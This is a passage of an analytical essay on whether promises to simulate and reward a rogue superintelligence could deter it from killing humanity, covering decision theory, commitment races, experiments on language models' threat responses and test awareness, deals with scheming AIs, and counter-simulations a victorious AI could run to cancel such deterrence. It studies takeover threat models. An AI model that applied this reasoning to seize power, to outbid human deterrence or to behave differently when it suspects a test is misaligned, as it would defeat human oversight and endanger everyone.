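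Both sides might also commit firmly. People could bind themselves to shut down every copy that attacks, and the AI could bind itself to attack no matter what anyone has promised. Everyone would die in the worlds where humans lost, and in the worlds where humans won, the survivors would build copies only to switch them off. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than Nash's bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

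One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the race pressures agents to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough to choose well. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he could not make the resolution binding. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could avoid the problem by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, leaving only the claim that the method could keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

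A rogue AI might therefore commit to a policy on threats early on, in a hurry and with little understanding of the subject. It could end up more stubborn than an ideal agent, or more open to pressure.

### What language models say about decision theory

Current language models provide some evidence about what AIs come to believe. Researchers usually test them on variations of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends whichever act would be the best news, which is taking only the closed box.

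In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about problems of this kind, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask what the model itself favors. The 2024 paper found that models that scored better on the factual questions tended to favor EDT over CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* adds that models that took one box in Newcomb's problem also tended to score higher on general tests of ability.

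Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 now answers 98% of the factual questions correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, confirms the earlier trend among the company's models. It also reports that models sided with EDT more often when they spent longer thinking.

An agent that sides with EDT can still give in to threats. In mechanical blackmail, an EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because refusing would be evidence that its secret is about to come out. Resistance comes from being updateless, as a UDT agent is. In the discussion below *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team behind DTBench said that only a few of their questions separate updateless theories from ordinary EDT, and that they tentatively planned to add more.

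Anthropic's transcripts are more relevant. In 102 of them, Mythos 5 explicitly considered what FDT or a related theory would recommend. It concluded 90 times that FDT agreed with EDT, and always gave the answer they shared. The other 12 times it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their answer in 10 of them. The model thus seems to favor FDT, but in every case it thought FDT agreed with either EDT or CDT. The transcripts therefore don't show whether it would follow FDT in mechanical blackmail, where EDT and CDT both recommend paying and FDT doesn't.

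One of the transcripts covered a problem called XOR blackmail. An agent receives a letter demanding $100 million and may also be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that paying could not prevent the scandal, and refused. Despite the problem's name, the letter is not really a threat, because its sender does not cause the scandal. CDT also refuses to pay. In its reasoning, the model identified the paper that the problem came from and noted "the expected answer". Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

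*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that models from early 2026 chose one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in a problem where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. FDT recommends both choices. "Thirder" refers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Thirders count awakenings, so they think the chance of heads when she wakes is one third. An AI that counted copies of itself in the same way would think it more likely that it was in a simulation if the survivors ran more of them. These models may therefore count copies in a way that favors simulation deterrence, but make decisions in a way that favors resisting its threats.

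### How training changes their answers

Training can change these preferences quickly. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may push a model toward CDT, because the training selects actions that cause high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 that shows how this could happen. In each game, Kimi could give up one point to give a copy of itself two points. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

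If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 points, each defector about 1.07, and the whole group 0.5. The training reinforces defection, even though every answer would earn a full point if all 16 cooperated.

After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and two the other way. It called cooperating with a copy irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterward. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it never said yes, before or after training. They thought that companies very probably don't train their models on games exactly like this one and that other training might easily reverse the effect. For comparison, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named FDT as their preferred theory 100 times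 out of 100.

A later superintelligence will probably understand these theories at least as well as Fable 5 does, so it is unlikely to give in to threats merely because it doesn't know UDT. But its makers may train it for much longer than Kimi was trained, and on tasks with very different incentives. Current models' answers are poor evidence of what it will prefer after that training.

### How they act

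Not all models act as their stated preferences might suggest. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but the oldest model defected nearly every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated at 100% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning, in line with CDT, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never above 80%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise.

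This matters for acausal trade, in which an AI would have to act on a prediction about a distant party. The six models that cooperated seem able to reason this way, at least when they are told about the similarity. But the game had no blackmailer, so cooperating with a near copy does not show that a model would refuse a blackmailer.

Tests with actual threats have had mixed results. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to get other agents to approve requests that those agents should have rejected. Instructions to use threats raised approval by about 6 percentage points across three settings, compared with 31 for deception. In one setting, threats had no detectable effect. The agents that approved never gave a threat as their reason. When agents negotiated a meeting time, those that used threats lost most of what they gained because more talks ended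 without a deal.

A developer can also try to set an agent's response to threats directly. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model to always give in to highly effective threats and never to empty or silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants unless a company ends a product line. An agent that followed these instructions would be nearly the opposite of Soares's AI, which he expects to refuse even a threat that would do it great harm.

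All of these threats came from a party in the same conversation, and little was at stake. No experiment tested whether a model would give up something it valued because people in another world might punish a copy of it.

### AIs that dismiss the simulation hypothesis

Some AIs might be impossible to deter for the simpler reason that they never take seriously the idea that they are in a simulation. Nelson described several in *Things that could go wrong*. An AI might destroy the world before it considers the question, though he thought this could still be a partial success if it later changed its mind and rebuilt a world for people to live in. No AI has enough computing power to reason perfectly, so it has to take shortcuts, and one of these might happen to rule out simulations. An AI might also evolve to treat the reality of its world as an axiom because acting as though the world is real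 proved so useful. Another AI might accept that it could be in a simulation but have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation.

Michael Vassar added in the comments that an AI might see a tiny chance of an infinite payoff that exists only if its world is real. Any finite reward from the simulators would then count for nothing, however likely the AI thought they were to exist. Nelson also passed on a suggestion from a reader, gwern0, that an AI might use more and more computing power to test whether its universe could keep up. The simulators would have to fake the results or deter the AI from running the test. Matolcsi later proposed deterring it by withholding the reward.

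Such an evolved axiom seems less likely for AIs that learn the way current models do. Companies train them in artificial environments, where noticing that a situation is staged can help them do well. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware that it might be in a test, sometimes without saying so, and that its awareness of being graded increased during training. Suspecting that a coding task is a test is still very different from suspecting that a whole conquered planet is one. Anthropic also found less awareness of grading when people were using the model for real work, so an AI trained this way might become better at distinguishing tests from reality, and more confident that its victory was real.

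## Whether a surviving civilization would pay for the simulations

An AI that is open to offers still has to believe that people will deliver the planets they promised. They made the promise when they were afraid of dying, and they only have to keep it once they are safe.

### The bill comes after the danger

Suppose people think they have a one in ten chance of keeping control of their future, and that a rogue AI would have to give up one planet to spare the Earth. If the AI is sure they will keep their word, a promise of ten planets is enough to win it over. Before anyone knows how things will turn out, people making this promise expect to give up one planet on average, since they have a 10% chance of giving up ten. In return, they survive in the 90% of cases where they would otherwise have died. Anyone who thinks saving everyone on Earth is worth more than about 1.1 planets should want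 to make the promise.

If humans win, keeping the promise takes ten actual planets rather than one expected planet, and it no longer brings any benefit. The AI that would have killed them does not exist in their world. In the worlds where it does exist, it chose by predicting what survivors would do, and nothing they do now can affect that choice. Keeping the planets causes no deaths, so under CDT they should keep them. A rogue AI that works this out will not expect a reward and will have no reason to spare anyone.

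The survivors can build the copies, watch them spare their simulated humans and then keep the planets, which would mean cheating an AI that had done what they wanted. They can also back out earlier by never building the copies. Most of the risk is in this second case because nobody would be there to object, since the copies would not exist and the people the promise was meant to protect live in another world.

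Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* uses patents as one example. Suppose a drug would cost $100 million to develop. With a patent, the company would earn $150 million from sales and patients would gain $200 million. Without one, competitors would sell the drug at cost, so patients would gain $400 million and the company would earn nothing. Once the drug exists, a government that considers only future gains should cancel the patent, because $400 million is more than the combined $350 million with a patent. Companies foresee this, so nobody develops the drug and patients get nothing. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best policy afresh each time.

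Governments honor patents partly because they want more inventions in the future. A surviving civilization has less reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises, because it only has to get through the arrival of superintelligence once.

Kavka (1983) showed in *The Toxin Puzzle* that the problem can arise within one person. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks her intention, and if she has it, the money is in her account by ten in the morning. After that she is free to change her mind. She would happily be ill for a day for the money. But she knows that by the afternoon she will already have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink it, so she does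 not intend to, and she gets nothing.

Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want. Beliefs depend on evidence, and intentions depend on reasons to act. Gauthier's view implies that if it is rational to form the intention to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. *On the Rationalist*, a paper about the puzzle, rejects his argument, as well as the idea that an intention is a promise to oneself that one is then obliged to keep.

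In simulation deterrence, the AI's prediction replaces the scanner. The AI is harder to satisfy than the billionaire, who pays for a sincere intention even if the woman never drinks. The AI gains nothing if people in 2026 sincerely intend to pay but later change their minds. However, the billionaire's contract forbids the woman from using outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing an agreement to give all her money to a political party she dislikes if she fails to drink. Humanity may use any such method, provided that it still works after superintelligence arrives.

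### The credibility gap

Michael Vassar raised this problem in a comment on Nelson's 2007 list, *Things that could go wrong*. He suggested that people might be unable to commit in advance to simulating the rogue AI once they had built a friendly one. Nelson agreed that this was a good point, and in 2012 he added it to *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* as the "credibility gap". He wrote that people might no longer want to keep their promise. Or, if the promise was vague, they might keep it in whatever trivial way was most convenient, such as running a single crude simulation that would not fool any AI.

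The Open Promise has this second weakness because its signatories owe something only if making the promise improved humanity's prospects, and that depends on what rogue AIs expected. The wording is consistent with either of two outcomes. If the AIs expected the signatories to follow through, the promise did some good, so the signatories have to follow through and the AIs were right. If the AIs expected nothing, the promise did no good, so the signatories owe nothing and the AIs were right again.

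The Open Promise is at least easy to keep, since it requires so few resources. But it exempts anything an individual considers blatantly unethical, so anyone who has lost interest in keeping the promise could use that exemption to avoid it.

### A child's vow

Matolcsi wrote in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if he lived to see a good future, he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, advised him against committing to this. Shlegeris thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully after the danger had passed, and to running the simulations if that still seemed like a good idea. He found acausal trade potentially very scary and did not want anyone to make stronger commitments than necessary.

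Wei Dai doubted that people could commit to running the simulations, because he did not see what they could do today that would bind them after superintelligence arrived. If they couldn't commit, or chose not to, nobody would know whether later humans would run the simulations, and he thought this uncertainty greatly weakened Matolcsi's argument.

Matolcsi said he wanted to commit because he expected to change. In 2024 he was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, and giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent it seemed obviously worthwhile. But a million years later, with his friends safe, he might have become a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and does not mind where it is. Giving up ten planets in exchange for one would then look like a bad trade. He did not think it would help to promise only to think carefully, because he did not trust his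 future self to reach the right conclusion with nothing at stake. He described the commitment as his current self yelling at his future self to save the others anyway. He also suggested a more cautious commitment, to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks had emerged and the costs and benefits were still about what they had seemed in 2024.

Wei Dai asked why the future self would keep the promise, since a child who vowed to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he got rich would ignore the vow as an adult. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he would not believe most people who said they would follow through. Matolcsi conceded that he could not really bind himself, but he thought the comparison supported him, because an adult would usually keep a childhood vow to spend only a hundred-millionth of his money on action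 figures.

For an adult with a million dollars, a hundred-millionth is one cent. Wei Dai replied that such a share seems trivial only because of how people value money today. An extra dollar matters less to the rich, partly because the best opportunities for spending it run out. He expected that utilitarians in the far future would spend resources directly on what they ultimately valued, and that opportunities to do so would not run out. If they controlled ten billion galaxies, say, a hundred-millionth would be a hundred galaxies, and with linear values the last hundred would be worth as much as the first. He also did not expect future people to feel they owed their former selves anything.

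This reply is strong if the future people care only about total well-being. They gain nothing by running the simulations, so they will refuse however few resources it takes. The reply is weaker if they still care somewhat about keeping their word or about the people of Earth. Matolcsi compared his own morality to a parliament in which the common-sense factions hold far more than one in a hundred million seats. If each faction can spend resources in proportion to its seats, those factions can run the simulations without persuading the others. He feared that they might have lost every seat by then.

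In the end Matolcsi accepted much of Shlegeris's advice. He agreed that nobody should promise specific actions until people understood how to handle blackmail in acausal trade. He did promise that, if humanity won and he was alive to see it, he would remember how scary things had been.

### Eighty people

The surviving civilization does not have to agree as a whole to provide resources for the simulations. If it divided the universe equally among the eight billion people alive today, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which Matolcsi thought would be roughly enough, though he did not expect exactly this division. He noted that it would take somewhat more than 80 people if humanity had a less than even chance of success. With a one in ten chance, it would take about 720. If nobody gave more than one part in 100,000 of their share, as in the Open Promise, matching the original 80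 shares would take eight million people, or one person in a thousand.

Soares had guessed that survivors would find better uses for their resources. He thought one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people have more fun together in one room than alone in two. Matolcsi answered that anyone who disagreed could use their own share of the resources to run the simulations. The future did not sound glorious to him if not even a tiny faction wanted to do this, or if such a faction was not allowed to. He also thought it inconsistent to warn people that AI would probably kill their children and then decline to set aside a billionth of humanity's future resources to make this less likely.

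I would expect most surviving civilizations to contain some willing payers, since all it takes is that some people were afraid before they won.

Matolcsi likewise argued that even civilizations that go on to succeed are commonly uncertain beforehand. But anyone paying for the simulations would also need their own resources and permission to run them. A dictator might allow them neither, and an aligned AI that acted only on humanity's collective wishes might not give individuals separate shares to spend.

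### Taking the choice away

Survivors could repeal a law requiring them to pay, unless an AI enforced it. Nelson's example of Alice and Bob, in the draft posted alongside *Adam Elga on deterrence*, relies on such an AI. Once Alice has built her friendly AI, nobody has to decide again whether to pay. But she builds it after the toss, when she knows she has won, so she could leave out the instruction to create and test an AIXI. To avoid that temptation, she would have to settle the design before the toss.

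Real developers may find this easier than Alice would. A company trains an AI to keep humanity's promises before anyone knows whether the training will work. If it works, the AI will run the simulations. If it fails, the company may have created the rogue AI, which will know what its makers were trying to do.

But people could not easily undo such a commitment if it proved to be a mistake, which is much of what worried Shlegeris. Kokotajlo resolved early on to be updateless and was later relieved that the resolution had not been binding, which is another reason for caution.

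The same difficulty arises in proposed deals with AIs that cannot yet take over. An unsigned proposal, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, would reward such AIs after the danger had passed if they had cooperated with humans. It concedes that the winners "might not want to spend resources on paperclips", but notes that many of those who made the promise may still be alive to keep it. To make the promise more credible, it suggests public statements by AI companies, a dedicated fund, and immediate rewards for AIs that admit to having bad goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal in which a cooperative AI gets a donation to spend on anything harmless. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until society was stable and people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

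People might feel grateful to an AI that helped them and pay it later, but a rogue AI that spares people in another world has done nothing for the survivors who would pay it. Nobody can guarantee the payment by putting planets in escrow before owning them, either. A good record of keeping promises might still help, because the rogue AI and the survivors share a history up to the point where their worlds diverge. If AI companies make promises to their models in the next few years and keep them, a later rogue AI will know about it, though it will never see what the survivors do after they have won.

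### Successors who need no promise

Nelson's 2012 list also includes the more hopeful possibility that the friendly AI follows a decision theory that leads it to spend limited resources on deterrence automatically, even if the people of its time object. Earlier promises would then make no difference, but f would be close to one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) could lead a surviving civilization to pay. The promise was a good deal before anyone knew the outcome, so a UDT agent still pays after it has won. Soares believes some civilizations would behave like this. He wrote that competent ones would probably look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, search for agents able to save the people in those other histories, and pay them. They would not need to have committed to this beforehand, because they would not treat their own branch of history as the only real one.

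The trade gives up more planets than it saves, so survivors who follow UDT and value every planet equally would not make it. To make it, they would have to care about the people of Earth in particular.

Whether a surviving civilization would pay also depends on how much of what it has learned it ignores. Greenblatt imagined civilizations insuring one another before any of them knows how competent it is, with the survivors paying for the rest. Soares objected that people do not share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor the size of a grapefruit, and that a competent civilization could think a little longer and realize it was not the smoker. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking. A UDT agent that reasons from such an early standpoint will pay for much less competent civilizations than one that reasons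 from what it knew shortly before it won.

Nobody can be sure that humanity's successors will follow UDT. DiGiovanni asked Wei Dai why he expected his future self to honor a commitment to UDT once doing so was no longer in that self's interest. Wei Dai replied that if his future self followed something like UDT, it would be because he thought it was right, not because of any commitment.

### The ethics of running the simulations

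People who would gladly give away the planets might still object to the simulations. Nelson wrote that later ethical rules might forbid creating minds for this purpose, and that a simulated AI might escape and cause a catastrophe for the whole civilization.

Ninety simulated Earths with eight billion inhabitants each would hold 720 billion people, all living through an AI takeover. An AI in a hurry to take power might kill many of them, even though this would reduce its reward. Matolcsi therefore hoped that the simulated humans and animals could be "p-zombies", which behave like conscious beings but experience nothing, or characters played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he wanted to give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be glad to have existed. He acknowledged that not everyone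 thinks later happiness can make up for every harm.

The same solutions do not work for the AI, which may well be able to suffer. No actor can play it, because the simulators need to see what it would really do. If survivors refused to simulate sentient AIs, a sentient AI in base reality would know that it was not a copy. Matolcsi was therefore willing to create sentient AIs, subject to his rule that every copy must gain from existing.

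Survivors with stricter principles could instead predict each AI's behavior without simulating it, as Greenblatt suggested, but this would not influence a CDT agent.

Some AIs might also want to use their ten planets for something monstrous, and giving them the planets would itself be an atrocity. Matolcsi would promise such an AI an honest attempt to find a substitute that it liked as much. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept 30 planets with robot foxes that feel nothing in place of ten with real ones. He admitted that there may be no acceptable compromise with some AIs, and those AIs would have no reason to spare anyone.

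### How likely payment has to be

The AI does not need to be sure that the survivors will deliver the reward. In the condition for compliance, f multiplies the total reward, so a larger reward can make up for a smaller f. The table shows roughly how much the survivors would have to offer if humans had a one in ten chance of success. The second and third columns are for a paperclip maximizer that gives up one planet by sparing the Earth. The last column is for an AI like the one in Nelson's example, which by complying gives up a thousandth of what it wants, but saves 0.999 of that amount if it is a copy.

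| Follow-through probability (f) | Total reward | Copies at ten planets each | Copies of Nelson's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 planets | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 900 planets | 90 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 9 million planets | 900,000 | 9,000 |

Even nine million planets would be a small part of one large galaxy. To deter Nelson's AI, the survivors may need only more computing time. But if the number of copies does not affect the AI's credence that it is in a simulation, it will comply only when f is above about 0.9%, however many copies the survivors run.

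When f is low, the civilizations that keep the promise must provide many more planets. If only one surviving civilization in a hundred keeps it, that one has to provide 900 planets, when nine would be enough if all of them kept it. The larger demand may tempt that civilization to break the promise too. For the same reason, people cannot always make up for a lack of trust by promising more. If a promise of 20 planets has a 50% chance of being kept, it is worth ten planets to the AI, which is just enough. If people promise 2,000 planets and the chance falls to 0.4%, the promise is worth only eight, and the AI refuses.

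Turchin suggested that a young AI would still want to take the deal because, not knowing whether later humans would keep their word, it would put the chance at 0.5. But ignorance alone does not justify that number. The AI could just as well assign a quarter to each of four possibilities, in which the survivors reward it in full, give it a trivial reward, run the simulations without rewarding it, or never run them. It would also know a good deal about people, since an AI trained on human writing will have read about many broken promises, and perhaps Wei Dai's doubts about this particular promise.

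However, Turchin's conclusion does not depend on his figure. An AI that is unsure about f should average the values it considers possible, weighting each by its probability. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that f is 0.5 and a 90% chance that f is one in a million, the average is about 0.05, and a reward of a little over 180 planets is enough. The average would be as low as one in a million only if the AI were almost certain that no group of survivors would ever be both willing and able to run the promised simulations. Matolcsi said he wrote his post mainly to give AIs evidence that some people would be willing.

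## Rival simulators and the AI's own counter-simulations

Even an AI that fully expects human survivors to keep their promise may have no reason to spare anyone, because non-human simulators might reward the opposite behavior. The AI itself could be one of these simulators.

### The AI simulates its own youth

Lucius Bushnaq described a counter-move in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A rogue AI that had wiped out humanity and taken over the universe could simulate young AIs that are about to seize power, and let them do as they like. If its younger self foresaw this, it would expect to be either real or in one of these harmless simulations, and would think it unlikely that humans were watching.

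Suppose that human survivors always keep their promise. As before, p is the chance that humans keep control, and N is the number of simulations they then run. If they lose, the AI runs M simulations of its own. On average, there are p·N AIs in human simulations, (1 − p)·M in the AI's own simulations, and 1 − p real ones. An AI that counts copies therefore has a credence of

p′ = p·N / (p·N + (1 − p)·(M + 1))

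that humans are simulating it. Solving for M gives

M + 1 = N·p·(1 − p′) / (p′·(1 − p)).

When p and p′ are both small, M is close to N·p/p′, which is Bushnaq's result.

For example, suppose humans have a one in a thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations if they won. Without counter-simulations, a young AI would be 99.9% sure that it was in one of them. To bring this down to 1%, a victorious AI needs to run about 100,000 simulations of its own, a tenth as many as the humans. It needs fewer because it wins in 999 worlds out of a thousand and the humans win in only one. Bushnaq added that the AI's simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

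### Copies with nothing at stake

In this example, the AI should still accept Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one, even though its 1% credence that it is in a human simulation is well below the 9% needed to make the offer worth taking. The 9% threshold assumes that an AI outside the human simulations is in base reality, where it loses a planet by sparing the Earth. Here, nearly all the AIs outside the human simulations are in the AI's own simulations, where there is no real planet to lose, and the chance of being in base reality is only about 0.001%. Complying therefore gives the AI a 1% chance of gaining ten planets and a 0.001% chance of losing one.

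The number of counter-simulations therefore does not matter if nothing in them depends on what the copy does. The condition for complying is still

p·N·R > (1 − p)·c,

where R is the reward per copy and c is what a real AI gives up. M does not appear in it, because the counter-simulations make the AI less confident that it is in a human simulation and less confident that it is real, both by the same factor.

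Counter-simulations can backfire if the AI first divides its credence between worlds and then among the copies in each, as a CDT agent might. With M counter-simulations, it complies if p·R is greater than (1 − p)·c/(M + 1). With the same odds and ten planets per copy, it would refuse if it expected no counter-simulations, but 99 would be enough to make it comply, because it would then be much less likely to be the real AI with a planet to lose.

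To cancel the humans' offer, the AI has to pay its copies for not sparing anyone. Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that running the simulations is not the real cost of the counter-move, and that the AI would also have to outbid humanity. If r is what each of its copies receives for taking the Earth, the young AI complies when

p·N·R > (1 − p)·(c + M·r).

In the example, the humans offer ten million planets in total, which is worth 10,000 planets to the AI given their slim chance of winning. To match this, the AI would have to give its copies about 10,000 planets in total to avoid giving up one. Matolcsi expected some humans to give up far more than a planet to save the Earth, but thought an AI with linear values would not make such a bad trade.

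A paperclip maximizer would also turn those 10,000 planets into paperclips anyway, so promising to do so gives its copy no incentive. To create one, the AI would have to leave the planets unused whenever a copy spared its humans. It would then make fewer paperclips in order to dissuade its younger self from accepting a beneficial deal.

The AI could cancel a less generous offer much more easily. In the example, the humans need to offer just over 999 planets. If they offered exactly 1,000, a counter-offer of about a thousandth of a planet would be enough to cancel the offer. Matolcsi wanted survivors to offer well above the minimum to guard against this. He also suggested simulating some Earths in universes much smaller than the real one, so that an AI would suspect the world outside had far more resources than its own and would have less reason to think it could outbid the simulators. He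 admitted he did not know how to reason about this if there might be an endless series of larger universes.

Bushnaq himself doubted that a simulation arms race would happen. Like Soares, he thought the number of copies should not influence a paperclip maximizer. He compared the situation to two people who might fight over a pie. If one would almost certainly win, they may agree to give the other a small share, roughly proportional to that person's chance of winning. Bushnaq did not see how simulations could make humanity's share any larger, or why it should be enough to preserve people for a billion years rather than a year or an hour.

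### Copies that can get what they want

Counter-simulations work better for an AI that can get what it wants inside a simulation, such as Nelson's AI, which wants to finish a calculation. If the mature AI lets each of its copies take over and finish the calculation, copies that attack succeed everywhere except in the humans' simulations. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of being in a human simulation falls below one in a thousand. With the odds in the example, this takes about a million counter-simulations, the same number as the humans run. Because of the AI's goal, humans need few resources to deter it, but it also needs few resources to reward its own copies.

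Matolcsi acknowledged the problem for AIs that want only to survive. Such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and let every copy live forever. He did not know whether it would prefer this to handing the universe over to an AI aligned with humans. Its preference would depend partly on how safe the handover would be.

This example again uses an AI that averages its chance of survival over all its copies, with nine human-run copies for every real AI and Matolcsi's terms of 25%, 50% and 100%. A real AI is certain to survive if it keeps power. If it gives power up, it has only a 90% chance of surviving, and nobody runs the counter-simulations. The AI lets every copy it runs survive, whatever the copy does to its humans.

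| The AI's policy | No counter-simulations | 90 per real AI | 900 per real AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 32.5% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| Spare the people | 55% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Hand over power | 99% | 99% | 99% |

With 900 counter-simulations, the AI no longer gains by handing over power. Sparing the people is still slightly better than refusing, because it improves the chances of the human-run copies and this AI has no use for the Earth. Matolcsi also expected this smaller bargain to hold. People might then keep their lives but lose the universe they could have had from such an AI.

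The AI also has a credibility problem. By the time it can run the counter-simulations, its younger self has already made the decision they were meant to influence. If it follows CDT, it has no reason to run them, and its younger self can predict this. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson foresaw in 2007 that an AI might make many simulated copies of itself, but he had in mind one that used something like EDT. A young AI of this kind might resolve to simulate itself later because it would take the resolution as evidence that it was already in one of its own simulations, which would be good news. Once it was sure that it was real, the resolution would no longer be good news, so it would have to bind itself while still unsure.

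Dr. Evil could avoid this problem by installing his brains in vats before the letter arrived. Elga considered the objection that if Dr. Evil remembers installing them, he must know he is not one of them. Elga answered that he should trust the memory as evidence of what Dr. Evil did, but not as evidence that he is Dr. Evil. A young AI has no such memory and can only predict what it would do if it won.

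### What other simulators might want

Even if the AI never simulates itself, others might simulate it. Soares asked why they would reward an AI for being kind to humans, when they could just as well reward it for being good at achieving its own goals or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He suspected that people imagine simulators who value kindness because people want things to turn out well. Even if some did care about humans, he expected their resources to be spread over a great many other aims.

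Michael Vassar had raised a similar worry in a comment on Nelson's list. For reasons people have not thought of, an AI might realize that it was more likely to be in some other type of simulation than in one that rewarded friendly behavior. Or a less likely type of simulation might offer a small chance of an infinite payoff, and the AI would then do whatever its simulator wanted.

Matolcsi answered that a young AI would ask who would want to simulate people on Earth about to build a superintelligence. The obvious candidates are descendants of Earth who went on to conquer the universe, either humans with aligned AIs or rogue AIs. He thought the humans had at least as much reason to simulate Earth, and probably more. If so, and if the AI is in a simulation, the chance that its simulators are friendly to humans is at least as high as the chance that humans win.

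Bushnaq's counter-move weakens one step of this argument because it gives rogue AIs their own strong reason to simulate Earth. Matolcsi also conceded that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it became radically uncertain about what they wanted. It could then ignore them all or obey whichever seemed most likely. He thought it improbable that many other candidates would be about as likely to be the simulator as a successful humanity.

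Uncertainty about what simulators want might leave behavior unchanged. Matolcsi thinks the same argument should convince people that they are probably in a simulation. But he has no clear idea what simulators would want from him, other than ordinary morality, so he tentatively concludes that people should act as they would have anyway. A rogue AI has more evidence of what simulators want, because people have published what they want from it.

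### When the incentives cancel

The dispute resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that some other god might reward disbelief. Here, let K be the expected payment from all simulators who reward the AI for sparing people, and U the expected payment from those who reward it for not doing so. Each payment counts in proportion to its probability. The AI should spare people when

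K − U > (1 − p)·c.

If K and U are equal, they cancel, and the AI takes the Earth because it still wants the planet. If both are much larger than c, even a small percentage difference between them can outweigh c. Suppose c is one planet, K is a million planets and U is 0.1% less. The difference is 1,000 planets, far more than c. If K is only two planets, a 0.1% difference is 0.002 planets, far less than c.

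Simulators whose rewards do not depend on how the AI treats people, such as a historian who only wants to watch, do not affect its choice, however many there are. Soares's simulators who reward skill have almost no effect if they reward the AI in proportion to how much it achieves, because giving up one planet hardly changes what it can do with the rest of the universe. They would matter if they rewarded only AIs that sacrificed nothing. The human survivors therefore have to commit more resources than only those simulators who want people dead or want the AI to use every planet it can.

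An AI that knew nothing about its simulators might treat K and U as equal by symmetry, but this relies on a kind of indifference that Weatherson criticized for treating ignorance as known odds. The AI would also have some evidence against symmetry, because people have promised to reward it for sparing them, and a promise to reward it for killing them would be much harder to explain. Vassar's infinite payoffs are a bigger problem because they would outweigh any finite K, though they would matter less to an AI with satiable values.

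Soares thought most of the competition would come from AIs in other worlds where humans had lost, rather than from simulators. One such AI might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turned one planet into staples. This offer does not cancel the humans' offer. The paperclip maximizer can make the staples on another planet, and if planets are scarce, the staple offer increases what it gives up by sparing the Earth. If the best alternative use of the Earth is worth two planets after allowing for the odds, then c is two instead of one.

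Other simulators may also side with humanity. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that much of it cares about not being exterminated and would give up a moderate amount of resources to save others. These aliens would add to K, though an AI that yields to every simulator may have little left to bargain with.

### Which worlds count

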